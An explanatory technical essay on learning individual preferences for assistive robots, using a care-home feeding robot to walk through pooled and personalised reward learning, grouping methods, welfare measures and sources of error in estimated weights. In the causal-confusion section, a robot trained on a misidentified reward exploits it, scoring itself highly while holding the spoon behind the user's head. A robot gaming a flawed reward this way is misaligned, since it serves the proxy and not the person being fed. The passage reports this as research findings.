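A care home with ten residents could train its feeding robot on everyone's answers. Each resident tires after a few questions and gets some of them wrong, but ten residents together give ten times as much evidence as one. Pooling their answers is difficult because the residents disagree.

Suppose seven residents have the spill-averse weights (9, 1) and three have the force-averse weights (1, 9). The robot can use the firm way, the light way or the clumsier middle way, which spills 3 pieces and applies 3 units of force. It asks everyone to choose between firm and light, and seven pick firm. A single reward fitted to these answers treats them as coming from one person who picks firm 70 per cent of the time. With b at 0.1, the noisy-choice model gives firm an 8.5-point advantage, but the true difference for every resident is 32 points in one direction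 or the other. The robot then feeds everyone the firm way, and the three force-averse residents get 14 points instead of 46. More answers from the same people would only make the robot more certain of its estimate. As with average weights, the harm would be smaller if the original middle way were available.

Learning from each resident separately also has a drawback, because a few answers from one person are unreliable. If a resident answers five questions, with a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right, most of their answers will be wrong about one time in six. Pooling answers from the three force-averse residents reduces this to 5 per cent, and pooling answers from the seven spill-averse residents reduces it to less than 1 per cent. Answers from similar people therefore help a lot, but the robot has to work out who is similar from the same few unreliable answers.

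### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of failure in simulation. When most users wanted a bowl on the desk, a robot trained on a single reward for all users put it there for everyone. When users wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze, one trained on a single reward went to a wrong place.

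Their alternative, variational preference learning (VPL), represents each user by a vector z of 8 to 32 numbers. A network called the encoder reads between 2 and 16 of the user's answers and produces a bell curve over possible vectors. A second network predicts rewards from z and the situation. The two train together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log P(\text{answers}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid \text{answers})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

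The first term is higher when z predicts the user's answers well. In the second term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the user's bell curve q is from p, the curve for users in general. β sets the strength of this penalty, which keeps the estimate close to the typical user when somebody has given few answers.

The policy takes z as an input, much as a weight-conditioned policy takes w, so a new user only has to answer a few questions. Like Mehta and Losey's scoring network, VPL doesn't need a list of penalties, but it also doesn't produce weights that a carer could read.

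VPL served users better than a single reward in simulations of moving through a maze, moving a box, placing a bowl and tidying a kitchen. One version of the bowl task had 100 users. Choosing informative questions halved the number of answers needed for the same performance. In a separate test on language-model data, VPL still predicted preferences better than a single reward when a quarter of the user's answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers contained no information, and VPL did as well as the single reward.

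A new user gives only a few answers because the training data already include many from other users. The training data contained 5,000 sets of labelled comparisons for the maze and 10,000 for the box. All the users were simulated, and Poddar and colleagues say that realistic preference data from diverse users don't yet exist at scale.

With less data, the method can stop personalizing altogether. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward network sometimes learns to ignore z, so all users share a single reward again and minority preferences are neglected. They tested for this by reversing all of a user's answers to create an imaginary opposite user. A working encoder gave the two users opposite vectors, while a failed one gave them the same vector. Training the encoder to produce opposite vectors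 for such pairs, along with two changes to the networks, reduced the problem. Their data came from language models, but a care home could run the same check on a feeding robot before relying on it.

### Sorting users into groups

A cruder approach is to sort users into a few groups and learn one reward for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) recommends this for language models as a compromise between one reward for everyone and one per user.

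Telling groups of users apart is hard if the robot doesn't know who gave which answer. When 70 per cent of anonymous answers favour firm over light, there may be two groups with opposite tastes, or one group whose members all slightly prefer firm and answer inconsistently. Asking about other pairs can help, but *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) points out that in some cases pairwise comparisons can't separate the groups.

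They ask for rankings instead, because a ranking links several choices by the same person. Their method can recover the groups, given enough rankings of K trajectories each, if the number of groups M satisfies

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

Each person has to rank six trajectories if there are two groups, and eight if there are three to six groups. Few people could remember even six mouthfuls well enough to rank them.

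Myers and colleagues ran simulations with 100 pairs of users, in which a model with two rewards became more accurate over 15 rankings, while a model with one reward hardly improved. They also had 26 people, in pairs, rank videos of a real robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. Their method learned from these mixed rankings, and it needed about 10 per cent fewer when it chose questions by information gain instead of at random.

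Recording who gave each answer avoids much of this difficulty, but Myers and colleagues object that one person can have several sets of preferences, like a timid driver who becomes aggressive when late. Similarly, a resident might mind spills more when wearing a clean shirt for visitors.

Someone also has to choose the number of groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose dividing the rate at which users disagree with their own group's preferences by the rate at which the two most similar groups disagree with each other. A lower ratio is better. Suppose that with two groups these rates are 5 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.08. Adding a third group lowers the first rate to 4 per cent, but two of the three groups now disagree only 10 per cent of the time, so the ratio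 rises to 0.4 and two groups remain the better choice.

### PREC, step by step

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed PREC, a grouping method for robots. Each user labels short pieces of behaviour as good or bad, and the program tracks who gave each label. The designer chooses the number of groups.

1. **Train a shared encoder without labels.** The program pools the recorded movements from all users and trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It keeps the network's internal summary of each state and action, which is 128 numbers long, and freezes it. Wrong labels can't distort this summary because the training doesn't use them.
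2. **Assign users to groups.** Each group has its own reward network, which works from the shared summary. The program calculates how well each group's reward predicts all of a user's labels and puts the user in the group that fits best.
3. **Update the rewards.** Each group's reward trains on its members' labels at full weight and on everyone else's at a weight of 0.05, which is the "leak".
4. **Repeat.** Steps 2 and 3 alternate eight times, so that better rewards lead to better groups and the other way round.
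5. **Train one policy per group.** The program scores the recorded movements with each group's reward and trains a policy from them, without further practice on the robot.

Sorting a person into a group takes much less evidence than learning their reward from scratch. Suppose one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.7 and another's gives each a probability of 0.4. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the first is 94 per cent likely after five labels.

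The leak helps keep a small group's reward from being fitted too closely to a few labels. If the ten residents give 50 labels each, the three force-averse residents supply 150. The other seven supply 350, which count as only 17.5 for the force-averse group, or about 10 per cent of its total. The outsiders' share would rise to 31 per cent if that group shrank to one member, but it is only 2 per cent for the seven spill-averse residents. The leak therefore also pulls a minority's reward towards the majority's much more than the reverse. A large enough leak would bring back the original problem.

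Kim and colleagues prove that each round either improves a single mathematical objective or leaves it unchanged. The scores are therefore guaranteed to settle, but the program may not find the best groups.

### Thirty simulated users

The tests used four simulated robots that run or hop: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Each of 30 simulated users had weights for three features of a robot's behaviour, and the weights added up to 1. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the features were stable posture, steady direction and matching a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, they were saving energy, stable posture and a regular gait. Each feature had a score between 0 and 1, and a user labelled a piece of behaviour "good" if its weighted score was above 0.5. Users gave 50 labels each for Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 each for HalfCheetah and Ant.

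The researchers first checked how well each method grouped users, using 50 labels per user and several patterns of preferences, from clear clusters to an even spread. The silhouette score, which is at most 1, measures how much closer users' true weights are to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though two of the alternatives knew which three features the users cared about.

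They then measured how well the policies served everyone, using three measures of social welfare. *Utilitarian* welfare is the average score across users. *Egalitarian* welfare here is the average score among the worst-off 30 per cent. *Nash* welfare is the geometric mean (all n scores multiplied together, then the nth root), which falls when scores are unequal. The table shows all three for the ten residents.

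| How the robot feeds them | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm for everyone | 36.4 | 14 | 32.2 |
| Clumsier middle way for everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm for seven, light for three | 46 | 46 | 46 |

If the home could have only one policy, the middle way would score best on the egalitarian measure and firm would score best on the other two. Having two groups scores better than any single policy on all three.

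Kim and colleagues compared PREC with a single reward for everyone, a more stable version of it, a separate reward for each user, a learned identity vector for each user, and VPL. With correct labels, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures for all four robots. PREC largely kept its advantage when the researchers added mistakes, skipped questions and other faults that altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

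They report those comparisons in a plot. The printed scores come from a test of PREC's parts and are averaged over versions with two, three and five groups. In each cell, the first number is for PREC without the label-free encoder and the leak, and the second is for the full method.

| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.786 → 0.798 | 0.555 → 0.574 | 0.773 → 0.785 |
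| Ant | 0.413 → 0.468 | 0.132 → 0.165 | 0.421 → 0.427 |
| Hopper | 0.680 → 0.766 | 0.564 → 0.585 | 0.672 → 0.753 |
| Walker2d | 0.482 → 0.577 | 0.188 → 0.481 | 0.447 → 0.572 |

The two parts clearly helped the worst-off users in Walker2d but made little difference in HalfCheetah. One of the Ant figures must be wrong, because the geometric mean (0.421) is higher than the ordinary mean of the same scores (0.413), which is impossible. The simulated users called behaviour good only if it scored above 0.5, so the average Ant user was dissatisfied even with the full method, and the worst-off users were very dissatisfied.

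The comparison is not entirely fair to VPL, because Kim and colleagues had to adapt it to good-or-bad labels and it had 30 users to learn from instead of thousands of labelled sets. Its lower scores show that it works poorly for a small care home, but it might not score lower than PREC with data from thousands of homes.

The best method also depended on the number of labels. On Hopper, PREC was well ahead of both the single reward and the separate rewards on most measures when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, separate rewards had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. Judging by how few comparisons Shankar and colleagues' participants completed, one person could realistically give 50 labels but probably not 500. However, when labels were scarce, the single reward was at or near the top on egalitarian welfare. If the priority in a home is its worst-off residents, and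 each resident has given only a few labels, one policy for all might do just as well.

### Fewer policies to approve

Kim and colleagues also argue that grouping users could reduce regulatory work. The US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use. A company that trained a new policy for every customer might have to repeat much of this work each time. With five policies, it could do the work five times and then assign each new customer to one of them.

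Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, made the same argument earlier, citing the years it took to approve an artificial pancreas. They also measured how much personalization a few policies can provide. In a grid of 25 squares, each of 25 simulated users wanted the robot to visit a different square and return quickly. A single policy has to visit every square, which takes at least 26 steps and gives each user at most 74 points. The average score was above 85 with three policies and above 90 with ten. The best possible average, with a policy for each user, was 93.6. Most of the benefit came from the first few policies, but the program was given every user's true reward instead of having to estimate it.

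The argument is plausible for feeding robots too, since five policies are easier to test thoroughly than five hundred. It also counts against a weight-conditioned policy, which is one network but can behave in countless ways. But neither study shows how a regulator would treat personal policies. The number of policies might matter much less if, for instance, a regulator accepted a proof that every policy stayed within the same force limit.

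### A user between the groups

Suppose an eleventh resident minds spills and force equally, with weights of 5 and 5. The home has only a firm policy and a light policy, each worth 30 points to this resident. The original middle policy would be worth 40, but it isn't available because neither group wanted it. The resident therefore loses 10 points at every mouthful, and a few accidental answers determine which of the two unsuitable policies they get.

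If the clumsier middle way were the only one available, this resident would lose nothing, because it is worth 20 points to them. Dividing users into groups is therefore bad for people in the middle when a good compromise exists, but without such a compromise, minorities do badly under a single reward. A third group would help the eleventh resident, but it would add another policy to validate.

People with unusual priorities may be too few to form a group. PREC also gives every label equal weight when it trains a group's reward. Kim and colleagues' simulated users all gave the same number of labels in each test, but in a real home, someone who tires after five labels would have a tenth as much influence as a groupmate who gives 50. The program could correct this by dividing the weight of each person's labels by the number they gave, but a few unreliable labels would then count for more.

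### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

Averaging scores assumes that a point means the same to everyone. This is true by design in Kim and colleagues' simulation, where every user's weights add up to 1 and every feature runs from 0 to 1, but real users' answers don't provide a common scale.

Suppose the three force-averse residents have sore mouths and mind every fault three times as much as the robot thinks. Their true weights are (3, 27). If they also answer a third as consistently, their choices between ways of feeding that earn the same task reward follow exactly the same pattern as before. But their satisfaction is very different:

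| One policy for all ten | Average if weights are (1, 9) | Average if weights are (3, 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 36.4 | 14.8 |
| Light | 23.6 | 21.2 |

With the same answers, the better policy for the home changes from firm to light.

Poddar and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem. The rewards that VPL learned for different users had very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that situation to others, which is always between 0 and 1. This is a good fix for training, but as a measure of welfare it would give the same range to someone in pain and someone mildly annoyed.

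Good-or-bad labels contain a little more information than comparisons, but interpreting them requires an assumption about each user's threshold for calling a mouthful bad. The simulated users all had the same threshold of 0.5. A real person who calls most mouthfuls bad may be suffering more than others or may just be stricter.

Nash welfare avoids part of the difficulty. Tripling one person's score for every policy also triples the product of everyone's scores, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the measure needs a meaningful zero, and it doesn't work if anyone's score is negative. For example, the firm way is worth −58 points with weights of (3, 27).

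Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that people need a shared understanding of each value before anyone can compare how much weight they give it. Measuring force in newtons gives a feeding robot something like that shared understanding, but it doesn't show how much a given force hurts, which varies from person to person.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge that maximizing total welfare can be unfair, and suggest using an outside option to guarantee everyone a minimum. For a feeding robot, this option could be a meal with a human carer. The home would ask each resident whether they prefer their assigned policy to being fed by a carer, and look for another policy if they don't. Residents would compare only their own satisfaction under the two options, so the home wouldn't have to compare one resident's satisfaction with another's.

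## Why can the estimated weights be wrong?

More answers, whether from one resident or ten, average out random mistakes. More answers don't help if several sets of weights explain them equally well, or if the robot never measures the fault that the user minds. They can make the estimate worse if people make different kinds of mistakes than the robot assumes, or if their priorities have changed since they answered.

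### Different weights, same answers

Under the noisy-choice model, the odds that a user picks A over B depend on two terms, one for the task reward and one for the penalties:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = b\,(R_A-R_B)\;-\;b\,w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)$$

When the task rewards are equal, the first term is zero and only the product of b and w matters, so the robot can't tell an erratic user's strong preferences from a consistent user's mild ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) deal with this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. That makes the weights comparable but doesn't show how much task reward the user would give up to avoid a spill.

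The robot can separate the spill weight from b by asking about options with different task rewards. Suppose a user picks a clean mouthful over one with a single spill 73 per cent of the time, so b times the spill weight is 1. The weight could be 10 with b at 0.1, or 1 with b at 1. The robot then offers a careful way of feeding and a quicker way that earns 5 more points of task reward but spills one more piece. The user would pick the quicker way 38 per cent of the time if the weight is 10, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 1.

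The robot can also vary the extra task reward until the user picks each option half the time. If that happens at 10 points, the spill weight is 10, whatever b is. But nobody can feel "10 points of task reward", part of which the simulator gives for moving the spoon closer. A real question would have to compare outcomes the user can judge, such as a mouthful with three spills and no mouthful at all.

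A user who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover from an unlimited number of comparisons. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the learner can infer how much better one option is from how often the user errs. If the user never errs, the learner can find out only which option is better.

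But this extra information comes from the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a user presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference, a robot using the usual formula with b set to 0.1 would estimate every difference as 22 points, whether it was really 1 point or 40.

**Two penalties can rise and fall together.** Erickson and colleagues' simulator has one penalty for the speed of the robot's hand and another for food entering the mouth fast. Suppose the robot moves its spoon at a constant speed in each trajectory, and the faster trajectory in every pair it shows the user has 2 more units of both penalties. Weights of (9, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 9) then all give the slower trajectory a 20-point advantage, so no number of answers can distinguish them.

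This does no harm until the robot learns to cross the table quickly and slow down at the lips. The new movement earns 8 more points of task reward and adds 2 units of hand speed, but the food doesn't reach the lips any faster. A user with weights of (1, 9) would lose only 2 points from the extra speed, for a net gain of 6. A robot that uses the average weights, (5, 5), calculates a loss of 10 points from the speed and keeps moving slowly, so this user misses out on 6 points at every mouthful.

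The robot can at least detect this kind of error, because its posterior still gives all three candidates the same probability. It can then ask about a trajectory that separates the two penalties. Tung and colleagues' method similarly rearranges the table to make a question more informative.

Many weight vectors can share one best policy, as with the firm way of feeding. Wilde and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values. A robot can therefore have badly wrong weights and still behave perfectly in the situations it has met.

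Different weights can lead to the same choices, so a robot whose estimated weights fit a user's choices in one setting may not behave as well in another. Suppose a fast spoon spills a piece of food half the time. One user loses 10 points for each spill, while another doesn't mind spills but loses 5 points whenever the spoon is fast. Both lose 5 points on average, so both would choose a slow spoon equally often. With a deeper spoon that is just as fast but spills only a tenth of the time, the first user would lose 1 point on average and the second would still lose 5.

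Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When a robot learns only from someone's choice of actions, and the reward may depend on what happens after each action, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose results differ in the new environment. Comparisons of finished trajectories don't have this weakness. The robot could show each user two fast mouthfuls, one that spilled and one that didn't, and only the first user would care about the difference.

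### When the robot doesn't measure what the user minds

Suppose a user has a weight of 1 on each piece of spilled food and 2 on each unit of spoon speed, but the designer left speed off the list. With soup, every extra spill comes with 3 extra units of speed. The robot explains the user's answers with the only penalty it has, and the estimated spill weight becomes

$$\hat w_{\text{spill}} = w_{\text{spill}} + 3\,w_{\text{speed}} = 1 + 3\times 2 = 7$$

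This estimate works well for soup. But sticky rice doesn't spill, so the estimate gives the robot no reason to slow down, and the robot brings the spoon in as fast as it can. More answers about soup would only narrow the posterior around 7, making the robot more confident in a wrong estimate.

The best evidence on this kind of mistake comes from a simulated feeding robot. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two trajectories a simulated user would prefer, using 52,326 comparisons for each task. They then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true reward.

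| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding network learned to reward the spoon's direction of movement instead of its closeness to the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon toward the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network therefore gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the user's head than to one in the mouth. It gave its own robot a score of 277 and the good robot 124, while their true scores were −27 and 129.

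Testing on new pairs couldn't reveal the error, because those pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs. The error showed up during reinforcement learning, when the search for the highest score took the robot to places the training data didn't cover. Penalizing the robot for leaving the range of the data made its performance worse.

These networks learned from raw measurements such as positions and joint angles. A robot that only estimates weights for a fixed list of penalties couldn't have learned to reward moving behind the head. It could still attribute the effect of one penalty to another, and Tien and colleagues came close to testing this in a further experiment. They hid the food from the reward network, although the simulated user's preferences still depended on it. The network put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and on joint angles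 and movements that were unrelated to the preferences. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts.

When the robot could see the food, it succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. That is much better than in the table, presumably because the training settings differed. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without any data about the food. Without seeing the food, the robot could therefore learn to feed someone, but it couldn't learn what the person wanted.

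One response is to drop the fixed list, as Mehta and Losey do, although their network can still use known penalties as additional inputs. But the scratching task suggests that a network may not learn the right quantity by itself. Scratching counts only if the tool touches the itch, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all of this information but still failed, even with more data and a larger model. When Tien and colleagues added a single input for whether a scratch had just happened, performance rose sharply. "Food spilled on the person" is a similar ready-made measurement, so a designer's list is worth keeping even if it is incomplete.

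### A push that no penalty explains

A robot with an incomplete list of features can at least check whether any weights explain what the user did. Bobu and colleagues do this by estimating b separately for each correction instead of fixing it in advance. If someone's pushes look almost random under every weight vector, they are probably pushing for something the robot doesn't measure.

For a push u, the robot finds the smallest push u* that would have changed the known penalties by the same amount. It then estimates

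$$\hat b = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose the user pushes with a force of 5 units. If the smallest equivalent push is 4.9, nearly all of the effort went into changing a known penalty. If it is 1, most of the effort went elsewhere, and the estimate of b is about 24 times lower.

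From this estimate, the robot calculates a probability p that one of its penalties explains the push, and uses it to shrink Losey and colleagues' update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,p\,(\Phi_H-\Phi_R)$$

In the earlier example, a push that lowered the force by 3 units raised the force weight from 1 to 1.3. If p were 0.1, the weight would rise only to 1.03.

Twelve people tested the new rule against the old one on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had a weight for the fault they were correcting, the new rule did as well as the old one. When it had no such weight, the new rule made its final movement significantly closer to the one the researchers had asked for, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. They didn't feel that the robot understood them any better, which is reasonable because it had only learned to ignore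 the corrections it had no weight for.

The check fails when a known penalty happens to fit the person's path. In another experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the cup while keeping it away from their own body, but the robot had no penalty for moving the cup close to a person. Some paths also stayed well clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a direct path past the laptop, and from one of those the robot correctly inferred that it didn't know what the person wanted. The estimated spill weight of 7 for soup would pass this check too, since the spill penalty explains every answer.

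The estimate of b can also be low when no penalty is missing. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula was to drop to table height at once and stay there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, even though the robot already had a penalty for distance from the table. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify that penalty.

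The designer still has to decide how the robot responds to a push it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask when it shares a task with a person, or dismiss the push and carry on when it is assisting someone at close quarters. Dismissing the push protects the weights, but it would be a bad choice for a feeding robot. Someone may push the spoon away because they are choking or have bitten their tongue, and none of these studies lists a penalty for either. The robot could instead stop without changing its weights.

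### People who are predictably wrong

The noisy-choice model treats every mistake as random, but people also make systematic mistakes, which don't average out. For example, they may judge an experience by its worst moment and pay little attention to how long it lasted.

Suppose a force-averse user judges each mouthful by its hardest press. In mouthful A, the spoon presses with 1 unit of excess force for six time steps and nothing spills. In mouthful B, it presses with 4 units for one time step and one piece of food lands on the user. The user picks A because of the hard press in B. The robot adds up the force, gets 6 for A and 4 for B, and concludes that the user accepted extra force to avoid a spill.

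| Candidate (spill, force) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance of picking A, with b at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill-averse (9, 1) | 6 | 13 | 67% |
| Force-averse (1, 9) | 54 | 37 | 15% |

If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the robot now gives "spill-averse" a probability of 81 per cent. After three such answers, the probability is 99 per cent, and the robot will press harder on someone who minds force most. A designer who had thought of this habit could instead treat it as a missing penalty, since a penalty on peak force would be easy to add.

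Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such habits matter. Their simulated people included some who were short-sighted, overly optimistic, convinced that they could control chance events, or attentive only to the best moment of an experience. The learner used each simulated person's behaviour to estimate which of 64 possible rewards they had. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting distribution.

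When the learner knew the bias, however, most kinds of biased behaviour could reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect behaviour. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver behind another car. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, so their behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in lane. Even knowing only the type of bias, and not its strength, was better than treating the person as noisy.

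All of these people were simulated with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real participants because researchers can't observe a person's true reward and would have had to infer it with the same kind of assumption they wanted to test.

Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of user who compare trajectories imperfectly. These users chose according to the noisy-choice model, gave a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, skipped pairs in which both options were poor, or gave more weight to the end of a trajectory. In the last case, the weight changes only slightly from one step to the next, but over 200 steps the first would count only 14 per cent as much as the last. Noisy answers made the trained robots much worse, but the networks still predicted new answers accurately. For two kinds of user, they predicted at least as well as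 with perfect answers. One network with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent, so a designer can't rely on prediction accuracy to choose between models.

Mathematical results on learning from behaviour also show that a wrong model of how the user chooses can make the estimated weights wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model of a perfect chooser tolerates no error, while a model of a noisy chooser tolerates many kinds of error if the robot only needs to find the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the noisy model tolerates only a wrong value of b if the robot has to rank all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild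 errors in the model can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

However, a wrong b matters when the robot already has its task reward and estimates only the penalties. Suppose a user has a spill weight of 9 and a b of 0.1, and answers questions whose options have equal task rewards. A robot that assumes b is 0.2 will estimate the weight at 4.5. It will still rank the penalties correctly, but it will spill an extra piece of food to gain 5 points of task reward, a trade the user would refuse.

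A wrong model can still fit the user's behaviour well. If the reward can take any form, the noisy model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. A short list of penalties can't fit every behaviour, which is why Bobu and colleagues can detect a misfit.

### When priorities change between meals

A user who wears a clean shirt for visitors at lunch may mind spills then but hardly notice them at dinner. Suppose the robot is estimating whether the user mainly minds spills or force, and each answer multiplies the odds of the user's current type by four. After ten answers at lunch, the odds that the user is spill-averse are about a million to one. If the user minds force at dinner, it takes ten more answers just to bring the odds back to even. If the candidates also include a user who minds both equally, the robot will probably settle on that type because the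 answers are evenly split, and its estimate will fit neither meal well.

The remedy is to allow for change before each meal:

$$P_{\text{start}}(w) = (1-c)\,P_{\text{end}}(w) + c\,P_0(w)$$

Here $P_{\text{end}}$ is the posterior after the last meal, $P_0$ is the starting distribution for a new user, and $c$ is the chance that the priorities have been drawn afresh. With $c$ at 0.1 and two equally common types, the probability of "force-averse" is 5 per cent at the start of dinner instead of one in a million. Three answers then raise it to 77 per cent. The drawback is that the robot starts every meal only 95 per cent sure of a user's type, even if the user hasn't changed.

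In *DynaMITE-RL*, Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to do something similar when nobody knows how often the change happens or what it looks like. They assume a hidden quantity stays fixed during a session and may change when a new session begins, without any signal to the robot. The network uses the history of states, actions and rewards to estimate the hidden quantity and the probability that the session has just ended.

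Three changes to an earlier method, VariBAD, make this work. First, the network learns how the hidden quantity tends to change, and starts each session from its last estimate. Second, training penalizes estimates that move away from the session's final estimate, since new evidence should bring them closer to it. Third, the network is trained to fit only the current session's data, because data from other sessions may reflect a different hidden quantity.

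One test used the itch-scratching task from Erickson and colleagues' simulator, with an itch that moved along the person's arm between sessions. DynaMITE-RL earned 231 points on average, compared with 115 for the best of five other methods and 82 for VariBAD. In a version that learned from recorded data, it earned 226 points, and a robot that was told the itch's location earned 245. Without the model of change between sessions, the score fell to 74.

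This is good evidence that a robot should model change explicitly, but weaker evidence about changing preferences. The robot can find an itch by scratching in the right place and receiving a reward, whereas a preference weight is how much of one fault the user would accept to avoid another. The method also receives the reward at every time step, and a feeding robot that received its user's reward that often would hardly need to estimate the weights. The averages come from only three training runs, though the gap between them is large compared with the variation between runs.

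A user's behaviour can also change while their priorities stay the same. Suppose a new user flinches at a fast spoon, making it spill three pieces, so they choose the slow one. After a week they have learned to hold still and the fast spoon spills nothing, so they choose it because it is quicker. A robot that had learned "this user likes slow spoons" would wrongly infer that the user's priorities had changed, whereas one that had learned a weight on spills would only need to update its prediction of how much each spoon spills.

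### SFIHILO: learning the body and the priorities together

Park and Collins (2026) build a method around this distinction in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (SFIHILO). The method is meant for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where nobody can predict how a setting will affect a particular person until that person tries it. It learns two models for each user. The forward model predicts the outcomes of a control setting, such as how much energy the user uses. The inverse model estimates how much the user values each combination of outcomes. For a feeding robot, the outcomes would be the spills and forces, and the settings might be the speed and angle of the spoon.

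Each round has four steps:

1. The robot tries a new setting on the user and measures the outcomes.
2. The user says whether they prefer it to the previous setting.
3. The robot updates the forward model with the measurements and the inverse model with the answer. The inverse model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships as well as straight lines. It also estimates the user's consistency b.
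4. The robot uses both models to choose the next setting.

At the end, the robot searches for the setting with the highest expected value, without further trials.

Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing the next setting: random choice, information gain, and their own strategy, *boundary lookahead*. They applied information gain, as in Bıyık and colleagues' method, to the outcomes that the forward model predicted. With information gain, an ideal question may call for outcomes that the robot doesn't yet know how to produce. Boundary lookahead therefore accounts for how each trial would change both models. It picks out a set of settings that the robot can't confidently rank against the current one. For each possible trial, it simulates the likely outcomes and answers, updates both models as if they had occurred, and calculates how much uncertainty about that set would remain.

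The strategies were tested on 30 simulated users, with eight settings and eight outcomes in the standard version. Each user had their own randomly drawn curves linking settings to outcomes and outcomes to satisfaction. The simulation included errors in carrying out the settings, measuring the outcomes and judging the options. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, users chose the worse option 24 per cent of the time when the options differed by 0.02, but almost never when they differed by 0.08 or more.

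The table shows how many comparisons the robot needed before it could predict a user's preferences on new pairs with 10 per cent error. The hours are based on Park and Collins's assumption of two minutes per trial.

| Questioning strategy | Comparisons | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 |

Even the best of these is far beyond what Shankar and colleagues' participants could have managed. But half of the test pairs differed by less than 0.08, and confusing two mouthfuls that similar hardly matters to the user. Predicting choices between pairs that differ by at least 0.08 is a more useful target for a care robot. When the test included only those pairs, boundary lookahead needed about 50 comparisons, or an hour and 40 minutes.

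Information gain did worse than random questions when there were many outcomes. Park and Collins suggest that it used trials on poorly explored regions where the inverse model was unreliable. Bıyık and colleagues' good results with information gain are consistent with this, since their robot knew each trajectory's penalties before showing it. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage across the range Park and Collins tested, and its forward model was as accurate as the one learned from random trials.

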